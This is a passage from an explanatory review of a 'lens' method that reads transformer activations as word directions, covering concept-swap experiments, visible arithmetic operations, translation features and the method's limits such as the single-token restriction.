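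The third experiment is closest to copying. A visible key determined whether the next token would show a state correctly or as its opposite. For one state, the key reversed the display half the time, so the same displayed value supported opposite conclusions in different contexts. The theory predicts a context coherence of zero for this state. The lens ranked it last, but its coherence in the transformer was much higher than zero. The researchers suggest that transformers may tend to use context-independent representations. For instance, the model might combine the key with the displayed value early and store the conclusion in a direction that has the same effect in every context.

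Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy models, and nobody has measured the three factors for copying features in a large model. In an earlier explanation, Yan and colleagues proved that the average Jacobian is the best-fitting linear map from activations to later outputs if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues included an error term for non-Gaussian activations and found that the error was largest in early layers.

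### One concept used by several operations

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a case in which different operations use the same content. They took prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "Most people in France speak", measured how much the activations contained of the lens vectors for "France" and "China", and swapped the two amounts. They made the same edit for every prompt, at every position across a band of middle layers. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

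The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations for each and 192 swaps in total. The expected answer ranked first in 76 cases, and doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the activations contained little of the original concept's lens vector. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

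The successful swaps show that even a direction for stored content can have different effects on the output. Replacing France with China has to make "Paris" less likely in one prompt and "French" less likely in another. This may be one reason Hoang and colleagues found so few single directions among features that carry a city's country. The lens probably labels the vector "France" because its effect on the country's name recurs across texts, while each of its other effects occurs in only some of them. However, Gurnee and colleagues scored only the top answer, so the swaps could also have a substantial effect on other words that is shared across prompts.

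Adding a lens vector may make even the word that labels it more likely only in certain contexts. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added the lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but the edit did not make it write the word earlier in its response.

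Some uses of a concept don't depend on its lens vector. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. After the lens vector for Spanish was swapped for the one for French, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. These results held across eight passages, even though the name of the language appeared in the lens readings at similar rates in every task.

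Nanda considered a simpler explanation for why swaps work on two-step questions, such as one about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" might share a general French component, so that swapping the country would also swap part of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues' timing results make this unlikely, because swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer. But when Nanda and two colleagues replicated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts.

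### Whether the operation itself is visible

The lens can show an operation if the model represents it in a direction that matches a word. While Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the readings included "mult" and "doubled" as well as the intermediate results 21 and 42. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is the correct result for (4 + 17) * 3 + 7. In another task, the model had to repeat or change an earlier choice depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the model answered, and swapping them reversed the choice.

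Nanda and his colleagues found a more abstract case in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readings for ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues. Steering against them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, and the researchers have not ruled out that the tokens merely accompany confusion.

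A word like "doubled" identifies the operation but does not show how the model turns 21 into 42. Nanda therefore describes the lens as a tool for finding the variables in a computation rather than its algorithm. The lens showed no labels for the other operations in the same calculation. The 21 appeared already computed, and swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The lens also did not show the step of adding 7, possibly because that step, unlike doubling, has no single-word name.

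Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the inputs and outputs of three transcoder features that help translate into French. One responds to the concept of water in several languages together with common French words, and promotes "eau". Another maps love to the start of "amour", and the third maps game to the first letter of "jeu". All three have the same role but promote different words, as do the "'board' is next" feature and its relatives in GELU-2L. The translation features' shared operation is apparent only when one compares their inputs with their outputs.

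The lens is probably less suited to features that help with copying by directing attention. Its vectors align strongly with the weights that determine what attention heads move between positions. They align less well, though still better than chance, with the query and key weights that determine where heads attend. Among a million SAE features in a middle layer, most had no sharp peak in their lens reading. One such feature marks the first digit of a page range in a citation, but its top words are unrelated to that function. A feature can have a flat reading because its effects cancel across contexts or because it weakly affects many words every time, and the reading alone doesn't show which.

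Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. The heaviest version of this intervention brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. Retrieving text from a prompt may therefore depend little on the lens vectors. But the researchers did not remove the vectors for the ten words the model was most likely to write next, which may often have included the copied word.

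### Single words and missing structure

Each lens vector corresponds to one token, so a word such as "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this by collecting activations just before about 12,700 common words and building a vector for each word. These vectors handled longer words better but sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists the single-token restriction as a limitation, along with the narrow range of layers in which the lens works best.

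A list of words also does not show how the words relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list does not show which one the model is looking up and which is the result. For copying, a reading could contain both the word to copy and an unrelated word without showing which a later head will retrieve. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings, and do not know whether these reflect noise in the average, concepts without a one-word name or content they failed to recognise. They also do not know whether early layers lack such concepts or represent them in a form the lens cannot read.

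Nanda expects these errors to matter more when researchers use the vectors to change a model than when they only read them. Removing an approximate direction leaves part of the concept in place. Steering with it strongly enough to make up for the error also amplifies whatever else the direction contains.
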